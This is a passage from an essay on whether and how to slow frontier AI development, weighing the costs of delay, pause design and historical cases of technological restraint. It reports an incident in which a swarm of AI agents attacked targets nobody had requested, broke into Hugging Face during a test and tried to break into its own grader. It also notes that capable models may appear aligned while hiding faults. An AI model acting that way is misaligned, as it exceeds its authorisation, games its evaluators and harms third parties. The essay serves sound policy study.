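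These results are a good reason to prefer a cap that moves with the evidence to a fixed pause or a permanent ceiling, but they rest on assumptions that fit AI poorly. The model assumes that the regulator can measure the technology's scale and stop a firm from exceeding the cap, but AI capability has no single measure. It also assumes that the firm and the regulator start with the same beliefs about how likely the technology is to be bad, which excludes a chief executive who sincerely thinks the danger is imaginary. Most importantly, the model has only one firm, so it leaves out rivals or other countries that ignore the cap.

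The theorems also don't determine where the limit lies, and it could be so high that no company would ever reach it. In June 2026 Koh and Sanguanmoo thought that AI might still be "some distance from warranting any policy action". They also thought the 2023 letter calling for a pause had been premature, because further scaling had done no significant harm and had taught people a great deal. They leave who should set a limit, and how to enforce it, to democratic deliberation.

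Most of the paper considers only one benefit of waiting, which is information. A short extension adds a second, which is that a bad technology can become a good one over time because researchers find a remedy or legislators write better rules. In this extension, such improvements become no easier, and may become harder, as the technology grows, and the adaptive speed limit is still the best rule. But the model takes the rate of improvement as given. If that rate is close to zero, time for safety research is worth very little, and only evidence about AI itself can show how high the rate is.

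### Why Amodei changed his mind

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Amodei called technological progress "inexorable" and wrote, "We can't stop the bus, but we can steer it." By September 2026 he wanted to slow AI development as well as steer it.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that a pause made little sense in 2023 because nobody could say how they would use the extra time. The models of that year could not act coherently as agents or carry out serious deception or cyberattacks. Studying them to learn how to align later systems would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Today's models misbehave in the ways that worry researchers, who can now provoke the behaviour, look for its causes and test remedies. For example, Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, describes a study Anthropic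 published that same month, in which the company deliberately trained a misaligned model and watched what it did. Amodei believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability would greatly reduce the chance of something going seriously wrong, if researchers used the time to advance alignment.

One of two developments that changed his mind was that AI had begun to speed up AI research. He dates the start of this acceleration to roughly the summer of 2026 and fears that, without checks, it could outrun people's ability to understand and control the systems they build.

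The other was the Hugging Face incident. In July, *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack* (Cameron, 2026) attributed the breach to a single agent, but later accounts describe a group. Citing an investigation by METR, Amodei describes a swarm of agents that attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, sacrificed themselves for the group's success, and tried to break into the system that graded their performance. He adds that similar but less severe incidents have happened at other companies, including his own.

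Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but Amodei worries about equally misaligned agents with greater abilities. He fears that in six to twelve months a swarm of them could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. His forecast depends on attackers improving faster than defenders. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, himself expects AI to be among the best tools for defending against careless or malicious AI. But defenders have to find and repair weaknesses across millions of systems, while an attacker can look for the ones that nobody has repaired yet.

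The incident and the faster progress make a stronger case for slowing down together than either does alone. By itself, the incident was a reason to build better containment, which a company can do while it continues training. Many people would have welcomed faster progress if the models had behaved well. But if engineers need nine months to understand and fix a fault of this kind, they can finish before the next generation of models arrives only if generations are far enough apart. With a new generation every year, they have time. With one every four months, two more generations, each more capable than the last, will have the fault before the fix is ready.

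Amodei still calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable" in his November essay, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, AI has great benefits, and he thinks companies can build it safely. His case for going slower therefore depends on how much safety work could be done in a limited amount of extra time.

### What needs time and what needs stronger models

The essay *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* asks readers who think the danger is silly what they would say about restraint if they changed their minds. This exercise is useful because some critics would still object, doubting that extra time would produce much safety.

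According to Ball, Amodei names four areas that would benefit from a slower pace: operational excellence, alignment, interpretability, and testing and evaluation. They need very different amounts of time.

Operational excellence includes monitoring models, keeping test environments sealed and removing faulty data and tasks from training. Engineers broadly know how to do this work, but it takes weeks or months and the attention of colleagues who would otherwise be rushing to finish the next model. OpenAI made time for such work when it halted some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks after the incident. *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) reports that the company also delayed the launch of its Astra model in September to strengthen safeguards. Companies can do some of this work faster by hiring more people, so it justifies only a modest slowdown.

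Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, is harder to speed up, because researchers may need one discovery before they can look for the next. The same may be true of alignment. The forum post *Anthropic, and taking “technical philosophy” more seriously* raises the possibility that alignment needs 10 to 30 years of serial research, meaning steps that have to be done one after another. Suppose a programme would take one team 20 years, and eight of those years are serial. It will take at least eight years however many teams join, and a two-year delay would provide a quarter of that time. If the serial part takes only one year, the same delay would more than cover it. Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth.

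Other safety work can't begin until stronger models exist. Critics of a pause point to the years before GPT-3 in 2020, when alignment researchers had no general system to study and relied on theory, philosophical argument and toy experiments. They think advances in alignment and capability are almost inseparable. Amodei concedes much of this about the past in his comparison with bacteria, and a researcher in 2029 may look back on the models of 2026 in the same way. More capable models also get better at appearing aligned while hiding problems, so a method that works today could stop working without anyone noticing.

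The objection is strong against a long halt at one level of capability but weaker against a slower pace. If the next six generations of models arrived every twelve months instead of every six months, researchers would study the same range of models and have twice as long with each.

Safety researchers will also have help from AI. Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, told the interviewer Tom Reed that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all seem to rely on some mix of training a model's character, monitoring it, and "scalable oversight", in which models help supervise other models so that supervision keeps up as they grow more capable. If AI also comes to do much of the safety research, a month of delay will allow more research later than it does now. If AI assistants made the work five times as fast, one month would yield as much as five months do today.

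This gives a company a reason to hurry now and slow down only at the end. CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, believes that Anthropic is racing to build the most capable AI it thinks it can control, and then plans to use its lead over its rivals for alignment research. CA23 expects that lead to be less than a month. Even if AI assistance made the research five times faster, this would amount to less than five months of work at today's rate, and the work would rely on the same systems whose trustworthiness is in doubt. If all the leading companies slowed down together, they could have more time at the same stage, without anyone having to win a race first.

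Institutions need calendar time most, because AI can do little to speed up an election, a lawsuit or a public argument. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello to another tree. He writes that AI models could barely write a sensible line of code four years earlier, and now write most of the code at the leading AI companies. If progress were slower, newer models would be less likely to make a law outdated before it takes effect. Legislators also don't need to wait for stronger models to decide who is liable for an AI agent's mistakes, or how courts should treat AI-generated evidence.

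### Is a year or two enough?

Some of Amodei's sharpest critics want a slowdown more than he does. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, which models the future of AI development. Lifland doubts that researchers, even with help from AI, are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence. The American lead over China is much shorter than the time they need, so Lifland wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and negotiate an international agreement.

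Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI companies to a driver in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon. Slowing from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour is not enough, he writes, and the driver has to stop. After reading Amodei's November essay, he thought 85 would have been a fairer figure than 50. Whether the comparison supports stopping depends on how far the driver can see. A car's braking distance grows with the square of its speed, so at 50 it needs only about 31 percent of the distance it needs at 90. Slowing down is enough if the driver can see that far, but hardly any speed is safe if they can't see past the bonnet. For AI, the equivalent is whether tests reveal a dangerous ability early enough for a company to stop before its models acquire it.

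In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that Anthropic can probably manage safety if it mainly takes operational excellence and people who care. If the problems go well beyond that, "things look rather grim for everyone". In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he complains that Amodei mostly asserts, rather than argues, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. The complaint has some merit. Amodei writes that the right choices can make the risks "very small", but the incident that alarmed him involved more than careless operations. A better-sealed test environment might have kept the agents in, but that would not explain why they attacked anything.

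*Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes Pachocki as saying that no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. His opinion is especially telling because the models that escaped were his company's, and because a chief scientist has little to gain by admitting this. It supports the claim that researchers need more time, though it doesn't settle whether they need one year or twenty.

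A delay may also gain much less time than its length suggests. Lifland estimates that if companies had to wait 60 to 90 days before using each improved model for AI research, they would fully automate that research only about two months later, and nearly all white-collar work would be automated about three and a half to five months later. But if a company put off a pretraining run by six weeks and carried on with its other research, dangerous capabilities would arrive only two or three days later, about 5 to 7 percent of the six weeks. These are median results from a forecasting model with wide uncertainty, and Lifland suspects that the last figure is slightly too low. The contrast still makes sense, because a company that can't do one kind of research for six weeks can usually do another.

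### Would people use the time well?

The record so far is mixed. More than three years after the 2023 letter, the institutions its signatories wanted did not exist, and Amodei was still urging Congress to regulate AI. A slowdown could even make legislators less inclined to act by making the problem seem less urgent. Companies may also put the freed resources into other capability work, much as OpenAI's researchers turned to other models when the company restricted Astra in August. A limit gives safety research a chance to catch up only if safety teams keep their staff and computing power and the company doesn't use the interval to prepare a bigger leap.

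Ball doubts that outsiders would learn much from the work, and writes that all four of Amodei's areas produce knowledge that stays inside the company. That is an overstatement, because Ball's main example is a study that Anthropic published. But Amodei admits that even when his company's reports run to hundreds of pages, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". This is one reason he wants outside evaluators to work inside AI companies.

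Those evaluators could measure something close to *q*, the share of bad cases that a year of waiting reveals. One team would train models with hidden faults, and another would try to find them without being told what they were. They would repeat this with each new generation of models. If the second team found a growing share of the faults, the extra time would be producing information a government could act on. If the share stayed flat or fell as the models improved, another year of the same work would be hard to justify, and the alternatives would be a different kind of research or a much longer stop. Planted faults are probably easier to find than accidental ones, so the result would probably overestimate *q*.

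## What would delay cost, and could it add danger?

Even if a year's delay produced excellent safety research, people would die that year whom superintelligence might have saved. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom (2026) thinks that a well-aligned superintelligence could cure all diseases and reverse ageing. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues for a global ban. Bostrom answers in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies". He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a risky operation. The patient may die from the operation but will die from the disease without it.

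A delay could also prolong poverty, since people in poor countries would wait longer for any growth that AI brought. Whether a delay is worth all this depends on how much safer it makes the outcome.

### The break-even rule

Suppose the future has a value of 1 if AI goes well and 0 if it ends in catastrophe, and *p* is the probability of catastrophe if companies continue at full speed. The expected value of continuing at full speed is then 1 − *p*.

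Now suppose that a delay of *d* years would lower the probability of catastrophe by *x*, but that each year of waiting loses a share *r* of the value of a good outcome. After *d* years a good outcome is worth e^(−*rd*), so the delay has an expected value of

(1 − *p* + *x*) e^(−*rd*).

This is greater than 1 − *p* when

*x* > (1 − *p*)(e^(*rd*) − 1).

If the risk *p* is 10 percent, a two-year delay is worthwhile at *r* = 1 percent when it cuts the risk by more than about 1.8 percentage points. At *r* = 5 percent, it has to cut the risk by 9.5 points, which is nearly all of it. For short delays, each year of waiting has to lower the risk by about (1 − *p*)*r*.

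The share *r* includes every loss from waiting, such as lost lives and income and the risk that a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic comes first. It is a share of everything at stake, including what people already have. In the earlier example of option value, a year's delay reduced the gain from a good technology by 5 percent, but that loss was less than 1 percent of the difference between success and disaster.

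### Whose losses count?

People who agree on all the facts can still disagree enormously about *r*. In "Astronomical Waste" (2003), Bostrom considered everyone who might ever live. If humanity's descendants could flourish in space for billions of years, a year's delay loses only about a billionth of the total. On that view, lowering extinction risk by one percentage point would justify waiting more than ten million years.

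Bostrom's 2026 paper counts only people alive today, who have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect to live about 1,400 years. Launching it immediately would then lengthen the average life as long as the chance that it killed everyone was below 97 percent, because a 3 percent chance of living 1,400 years averages out to about 40 years.

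That figure compares launching now with never launching, and most supporters of a slowdown want neither. Bostrom therefore also works out how long to wait. Let *p*₀ be the risk today, *s* the rate at which safety work reduces it, *m*₀ the yearly risk of death before superintelligence and *m*₁ the much lower risk afterwards. The best delay is

*t* = (1/*s*) ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *s*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. Bostrom sets *m*₀ at 2.5 percent. If the risk starts at 50 percent and safety work removes a fifth of what remains every year, the best delay is about seven years. If the work removes nine-tenths a year, the job is nearly done after 20 months. If it removes only 2 percent, waiting achieves so little that people should launch at once. With a starting risk of 10 percent and a fifth removed each year, they should wait about five weeks.

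Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, thinks Bostrom's death rate is too high. He seems right to me. A rate of 2.5 percent would mean about 200 million deaths a year, but the actual number is about 60 million, or 0.75 percent of people. Bostrom derives his rate from the average of 40 years that people have left, as if their risk of dying were the same every year, but most people face little risk until they are old. With 0.75 percent in the formula, the five-week delay becomes about five and a half years, or somewhat less if we account for people aging during the delay.

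The table applies the break-even rule to a 10 percent risk. A delay longer than the one in the last column could not be worthwhile, even if it made AI perfectly safe.

| What a year's delay loses | *r* | Cut in risk needed for a two-year delay | Longest worthwhile delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| A billionth of humanity's long future | 0.0000001% | almost none | about 105 million years |
| The chance of another existential catastrophe, on Carlsmith's estimate | 0.1% | 0.2 points | about 105 years |
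| Lives, at the present death rate | 0.75% | 1.4 points | 14 years |
| Lives, at Bostrom's rate | 2.5% | 4.6 points | about 4 years |
| The life of one person aged about 80 | 5% | 9.5 points | about 2 years |

Carlsmith concludes that a delay is worth continuing as long as it lowers the risk from misaligned AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point a year. He thinks a delay could do this quite easily for the first few years, though perhaps not for decades. Binder (2021) uses similar reasoning in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, but was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. Binder adds that selfish people who want to survive should accept even more risk.

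Bostrom's 97 percent limit on acceptable risk also depends on how people value a very long life. If they care 3 percent less about each year than about the one before, the limit falls to about 44 percent. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33 percent. Carlsmith points out that if Bostrom had described people's interests correctly, people ought to be obsessed with surviving until superintelligence arrives, and hardly anyone is.

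Bostrom's advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He expects safety research to go fastest once researchers can study the finished system, so he would reach that point quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment. This is a strong argument against stopping too early, but it requires that someone be able to stop at the end, and Bostrom notes that the leading developer is only a few months ahead of its rivals. The plan also depends on the danger coming at deployment, but OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test.

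In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström calls the paper's support for acceleration "abhorrent" in present circumstances. In *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, a discussion on LessWrong, one critic said the calculation leaves out almost every moral and practical problem, but expected people to quote the surgery comparison as a general argument for speed anyway. The reply was that concern for existing people may be only one part of a sound moral view, but its implications are still worth working out. The paper includes a disclaimer that it does not support any particular policy.

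I think it does establish that much of the argument for a long delay depends on counting future generations. Someone who cares only about people alive today can consistently support a slowdown of a few years, but they need evidence that safety research is progressing quickly.

### How much danger is wealth worth?

Economists have asked the same question about income. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) imagines that AI makes consumption grow by 10 percent a year but brings a 1 percent chance of human extinction each year people use it. People can stop using it at any time and keep their gains.

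Jones starts from the value Americans place on a year of life, about $250,000, which is roughly six times what an average person consumes in a year. Another year of AI is worth the danger as long as this multiple is smaller than the growth rate divided by the risk, which is 10 in his example. The multiple rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and extra money does less for them, and once it reaches 10 they should switch the AI off.

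How soon this happens depends on γ, which describes how quickly extra money loses its value. At γ = 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's welfare. People should then use the AI for 40 years, which would make them 55 times richer but carry a one-in-three chance of extinction. US income per person only doubled in the past 40 years, according to SIEPR's *At what point do we decide AI’s risks outweigh its promise*. At γ = 2, each doubling adds half as much as the last. People should then stop after four and a half years, when they are 57 percent richer and have run a 4 percent risk of extinction. If the danger is 2 percent a year instead of 1, they should not start at either value of γ.

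At γ = 2, even infinite wealth adds little to welfare. In Jones's units, the average American's welfare today is 6, and no amount of money can raise it above 7. That person should therefore accept at most a one-in-seven chance of extinction in exchange for infinite wealth.

Poor people have more to gain. At γ = 2 and a risk of 2 percent a year, someone consuming half as much as the average American should want to use the AI for more than five years, while the average American should refuse. This is uncomfortable for people in rich countries who call for restraint, though faster growth helps the poor only if some of it reaches them.

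Jones finds that a higher γ makes people more cautious, but that they can accept much larger dangers if AI also lengthens lives, because extra years of life do not lose value as quickly as extra money does. The economic case for haste therefore depends mainly on medicine. By these calculations, greater wealth alone justifies only a small risk of extinction.

Jones says that the yearly risks in his calculations are "completely made up", and raising them from 1 to 2 percent reverses the answer. His simple model also leaves out safety research, so people who switch the AI off learn nothing that would let them switch it back on safely. The model can therefore help estimate how much danger might be worth accepting, but not whether waiting would reduce that danger.

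### Could faster growth make people safer?

Jones's model also treats standing still as perfectly safe. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) starts from a world that already has dangerous technologies. If people face some danger every year until they develop better technology, moving faster shortens their exposure. Faster growth also makes them richer, and rich societies are willing to give up more for safety. Risk might then rise at first and fall later, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve.

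Suppose a slowly growing society faces a 1 percent risk of catastrophe a year and takes 40 years to become rich enough to remove that risk. Its total risk is about 33 percent. A society that grows faster might face 2 percent a year but escape after ten years, with a total risk of about 18 percent. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes this trade of more danger each year for fewer dangerous years as counter-intuitive but central to the argument. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's 2025 version concludes that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and may easily be high. Below that rate, faster growth makes people richer and lowers their total risk.

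This is the best reason to doubt that slower is automatically safer. But a good outcome depends on society recognising the danger and spending its new wealth on reducing it. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) warns that a lack of coordination could prevent this, or that an AI's values might become fixed before people realise how large the risk is. A commenter in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a forum discussion of an early draft, argues that countries that fear conquest will spend money on dangerous technology however rich they are. In that draft, Aschenbrenner allowed that catastrophe may be unavoidable if risk grows quickly with the economy and research soon yields less.

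According to a forum *Summary* of his work, the philosopher David Thorstad also objects that the early model ties danger to how much people consume, when the most worrying risks probably come from new technology. If the research that makes people rich enough to care about safety also creates the threat, the added wealth does not help much.

The 2024 result also concerns acceleration across every sector at once. Pacing frontier AI would still let researchers improve vaccines, reactor safety and computer network defences. If superintelligence is mainly a single dangerous transition, reaching it sooner doesn't avoid the danger and may leave people less prepared. The growth argument is much stronger against a general retreat from technology than against slowing one part of it. That argument would apply to AI if other dangers were growing fast and only more advanced AI could contain them. Carlsmith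 calls this his biggest doubt about an ideal slowdown, since AI is already giving more people the means to cause a biological catastrophe.

### A sudden jump after a pause

All these calculations assume that a slowdown works as intended. A badly designed one might only postpone progress, which would then come all at once.

Suppose a government forbids large training runs for three years, but factories keep making chips and researchers keep improving their methods. If the stock of chips doubles every year, companies will have eight times as many when the ban ends. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, each unit of compute becomes about 23 times as effective over the three years. The first model trained after the ban could then have the equivalent of about 180 times as much compute as the last model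 trained before the ban.

*We're Not Ready*, an essay on pauses, warns that progress after a pause might be far faster than if nobody had paused, with a more intense international race. Society would also have had no practice with intermediate models. Bostrom describes an extreme case in which a pause lasts until dangerous AI can run on ordinary consumer hardware and no government can control it.

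Supporters of a slowdown can reply that the jump comes from lifting the restriction all at once. With a speed limit, companies would have to use their extra chips gradually. Carlsmith likewise prefers safety conditions at every new level of capability to a single pause followed by a renewed race. He also expects methods to improve more slowly during a pause, because researchers need computing power for their experiments. He adds that companies might buy fewer chips if they couldn't train with them.

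These replies weaken the objection but don't remove it. The more chips a company has in reserve, the more it gains by breaking the limit or persuading a new government to repeal it. To avoid this, a government would have to restrict chip production as well, which would make the AI services people already rely on more expensive.

### Less careful developers

A slowdown can also change who builds frontier AI. Bostrom fears that work would go underground or move to less scrupulous companies and less cooperative states. An exemption for national security could shift work from civilian laboratories to military ones, where the public would know less about it. *We're Not Ready* points out that if rules rely mainly on companies' honesty, the people most worried about the risks may leave frontier development to those who worry least.

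Under the break-even rule, the two-year delay at *r* = 1 percent has to lower a 10 percent risk by 1.8 points to be worthwhile. Suppose it lowers the risk by 3 points if everyone obeys, but raises it by 4 points if careless developers take the lead. The delay is then worthwhile only if the chance of careless developers taking the lead is below about 17 percent.

Carlsmith thinks there is a good chance of preventing that result for a few years. Frontier training needs large data centres and chips that only a few companies can make, so governments can find much of it. This advantage gradually weakens as better methods reduce the compute needed. If the leading developers stopped while methods improved at the recent rate, a developer with a tenth of their compute would catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. Governments could compensate by tightening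 compute limits over time. Carlsmith is less hopeful about pauses that last for decades, because officials can't easily see whether researchers in another country are improving their methods in secret.

He also criticises supporters of restraint for being too reluctant to admit that it could help authoritarian governments. An agreement might keep every country in its current position, but he expects many real slowdowns to shrink or erase democracies' lead. He doubts that anyone can ignore the danger of permanent dictatorship just because extinction would be worse. But he also thinks rival states may each prefer restraint as long as the other shows it, so assuming that a rival will cheat can help cause the cheating.

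### The power to enforce a limit

Governments that can find and stop forbidden AI work could use the same powers for other purposes. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) argues that regulation could leave the most powerful technology with groups rich enough to train it or ruthless enough to steal it, and that these groups might become more powerful than any state. It favors spreading the technology widely through open-source development, in which anyone may use and modify a model.

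Carlsmith, who supports restraint, calls the concentration of power one of his central concerns, but he is fairly comfortable with regulation inside a single country. The US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft without building any and leaves manufacturers free to compete. An AI regulator could similarly approve or refuse a training run without controlling the model.

This separation is harder to keep between countries. To judge whether a new American model was safe, an international inspector might need to know exactly how its developers made it, and the United States would fear that this knowledge would reach China. Governments could avoid the problem by merging their projects, or one country could become strong enough to impose the rules on everyone else. Either way, very few people would control the most capable AI. Carlsmith thinks the surveillance needed to detect secret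 research on better methods would be even more frightening than inspections of data centres.

He replies that an unrestricted race could also give one company or government extraordinary power, and that a slowdown would give people time to strengthen the checks on that power. He suggests dividing oversight among several independent bodies, publishing what they do and giving their powers an expiry date. These safeguards would help, but a government willing to abuse the powers may also be willing to renew them. The objection is strongest against a permanent worldwide ban and weakest against a domestic licence for very large training runs.

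### Rules that never end

Temporary restrictions can become permanent without anyone deciding that they should. Bostrom compares the people in charge to a swimmer who has decided to get into cold water but keeps waiting another minute. Each year, officials might agree that superintelligence should come eventually, but not yet. Those who are neither old nor ill would also have less reason to hurry than many of the people they govern. Critics of over-regulation often say that something similar happened to nuclear power.

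Bostrom thinks competition would probably prevent endless postponement. An agreement that gives a single international body wide discretion is the most likely to last too long, though it is also the best at preventing cheating.

One remedy is to state in advance what would lift the restriction, without setting the standard too high. Carlsmith objects to demands for a formal proof of safety or an overwhelming consensus, because other dangers continue while people wait. If the risk from AI has fallen to 1 percent and safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, another year of waiting would lower it by only 0.1 percentage points. That reduction barely justifies the delay for someone who cares only about the survival of civilisation and accepts Carlsmith's estimate of the other threats to it, and it does not justify the delay for anyone who also counts the people dying each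 year.

A pause can also fail by coming too soon. Bostrom notes that if nothing alarming happens, people may conclude that the pause was pointless and refuse to pause later, when it would do more good.

### Resilience

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) think both sides pay too much attention to the speed of the technology. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they think the pace of its effects will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change. For example, an AI system might design a promising drug in days, but doctors would still need years of clinical trials to find out whether it works. Kapoor and colleagues would look for ways to make those trials faster.

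This reduces the harm a modest slowdown would do. If hospitals already have more promising drugs than they can test, getting a better model this year instead of next may not save anyone sooner. It also weakens Bostrom's case for haste, which depends on superintelligence reducing deaths very soon after its launch.

By the same reasoning, some of the benefits of a slowdown would be smaller. If employers take ten years to reorganise around AI, workers have some time to adapt even when models improve every few months. Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing change "can buy valuable time", but object when preserving the present becomes a goal in itself. Their example is resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers.

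Kapoor and colleagues want a broad set of defences in which alignment is only one part. They think the most neglected defence is resilience, a society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. A hospital that can treat patients while its computers are down is safer from an AI-assisted cyberattack, whichever company's model the attackers used. This is an advantage over limits on frontier training, because Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable models to remain widely available.

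Resilience has drawbacks, and it takes time to build, so faster AI development makes it harder to achieve. It also works best against harms that people survive. Kapoor and colleagues take recursive self-improvement seriously, but doubt that success on tasks with easily checked answers shows that AI can do open-ended research. In their first tests, expert reviewers rejected the papers that frontier agents wrote. Stronger institutions may be able to handle much of the danger if AI systems remain weak at such research. But if the systems soon improve, they could speed up their own development inside an AI company, and slow-moving hospitals, courts and employers would do little to hold them back.

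## Have societies held back a technology before?

In 2025 Amodei called technological progress "inexorable". If he is right, the costs and benefits of delay hardly matter, because somebody will always build any technology worth building. A single historical example of a feasible, valuable technology that people declined to build for decades would disprove this as a universal law. Showing that restraint is likely to work for AI would take much more evidence.

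### Lists of unbuilt technologies

In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Katja Grace (2022) lists technologies that she guesses are valuable and that people have drastically slowed over safety or ethical concerns. They include nuclear energy, fracking, genetically modified food, human cloning, geoengineering, new recreational drugs and much medical research. She concludes that this kind of slowing is common and that economic forces are weaker than people think. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, although bacterial illness was killing about 300,000 Americans a year.

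Grace also points out that coordination can be easy. The whole world avoids eating sand, for example, because hardly anyone would gain from eating it. If every developer believed that superintelligence would kill its makers, nobody would need a treaty to stop them from building it. But many developers don't believe this, and those who think the risk is moderate may still want to go ahead.

The legal scholar Matthijs Maas gives a longer list in an essay for Verfassungsblog, *Paths Untaken* (2022). The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up radiological "death dust" weapons. The physicist Edward Teller planned a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but it was never built. For centuries, English investors avoided mechanised sawmills because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them.

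Lists like these can understate or overstate restraint. Maas argues that they understate it, because people forget the weapons that nobody built. When a government does give something up, later observers tend to assume that it would never have worked. But some of these projects were poor investments. Nuclear-powered aircraft were expensive as well as dangerous, so their absence is weak evidence that people can resist a profitable technology. Someone looking for restraint will also find it, and a list of successes leaves out the attempts that failed. AI Impacts, Grace's research group, had investigated only three of the cases in its collection *Incentivized technologies not pursued* when it last updated the page in 2023, and had marked the rest as merely plausible.

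Five better-documented cases allow a closer look at who wanted a technology and what held it back.

### Recombinant DNA

In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, planned to put genes from a tumour virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. A colleague at another laboratory feared that the altered bacteria might spread cancer, and Mertz dropped the experiment. Other biologists soon learned to splice DNA from different species, which made such experiments much easier.

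In July 1974 Berg and other leading biologists published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to stop two kinds of experiment. One gave bacteria new resistance to antibiotics, and the other joined genes from animal viruses to plasmids, the small rings of DNA that carry genes into bacteria. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) reports that they asked only for caution with a third kind, which used animal DNA. Many scientists protested, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* records that everyone observed the halt.

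The moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments lasted about seven months. In February 1975, some 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed, though not unanimously, to resume work under strict rules. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued those rules in July 1976. The rules set a level of containment for each type of experiment, from ordinary laboratory practice to airlocks and showers on leaving. For some experiments, researchers had to use bacteria so weakened that only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. Congress passed no law, but the NIH could enforce the rules by withdrawing its money, which paid for most of the research.

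The rules came under commercial pressure almost at once. Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, during the halt. By 1977 several teams were racing to make insulin in bacteria, and a researcher at the University of California, San Francisco, used a plasmid that the NIH had not yet certified. After discovering the breach, the researcher's team kept working with the altered bacteria for a time, then destroyed them. Genentech, a new company, found a legal way around the rules, which required a laboratory of the highest security for copying the natural human gene but did not cover artificial genes. Its partners built an artificial gene, and the company had bacterial insulin by September 1978. A limit on pretraining could have the same weakness if companies can reach the same capability through reinforcement learning.

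The epidemics that people feared from recombinant DNA never came. Berg writes in *Asilomar and recombinant DNA* (2004) that scientists had since carried out hundreds of millions of experiments without a documented hazard to public health. The halt shows that a whole field can stop, but not that stopping prevented a disaster. Scientists also gave up little by stopping, and the NIH began relaxing its rules in late 1978 as the evidence came in.

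Berg credited the success partly to the scientists doing the work, who warned of the risks themselves before anyone had taken a fixed position against them. The employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" also warned about their own work. But Berg doubted that the model would succeed again where economic self-interest and deep ethical conflict were involved, and frontier AI companies already have far more money at stake than Stanford did in 1974.

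### Cloned and gene-edited children

After scientists in Scotland cloned Dolly the sheep in 1996, some people hoped that human cloning would help infertile couples, and others defended it as a matter of reproductive freedom. Opponents feared that a cloned child would grow up being compared to the person they were cloned from. Langlois (2017), in *The global governance of human cloning*, notes that both sides mostly agreed that trying to clone a person would be unethical at the time, because so many animal clones had failed.

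Even so, governments could not agree on a treaty. France and Germany proposed one at the United Nations in 2001, but countries split over whether it should also ban cloning embryos for research. After four years they settled for an ambiguous, non-binding declaration, which passed by 84 votes to 34 with 37 abstentions. The Center for Public Integrity's *Dim chance for global cloning ban* (2004) reported that fewer than 30 of 191 countries had outlawed reproductive cloning. Yet nobody has shown that they have cloned a child. Few people wanted to, the risks were obvious, and a scientist who tried would have been disgraced.

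Societies have also held back from editing the genes of embryos that will become children, with one famous breach. In 2018 the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had altered to protect them from HIV. Scientific American's *What CRISPR-Baby Prison Sentences Mean for Research* reports that scientists condemned the experiment, partly because the twins had not been at high risk of infection. A Chinese court sentenced He to three years in prison, and MIT Technology Review's *He Jiankui sentenced to three years in prison for CRISPR babies* (2019) reports that he also received a fine of about $425,000 and a lifetime ban from reproductive medicine.

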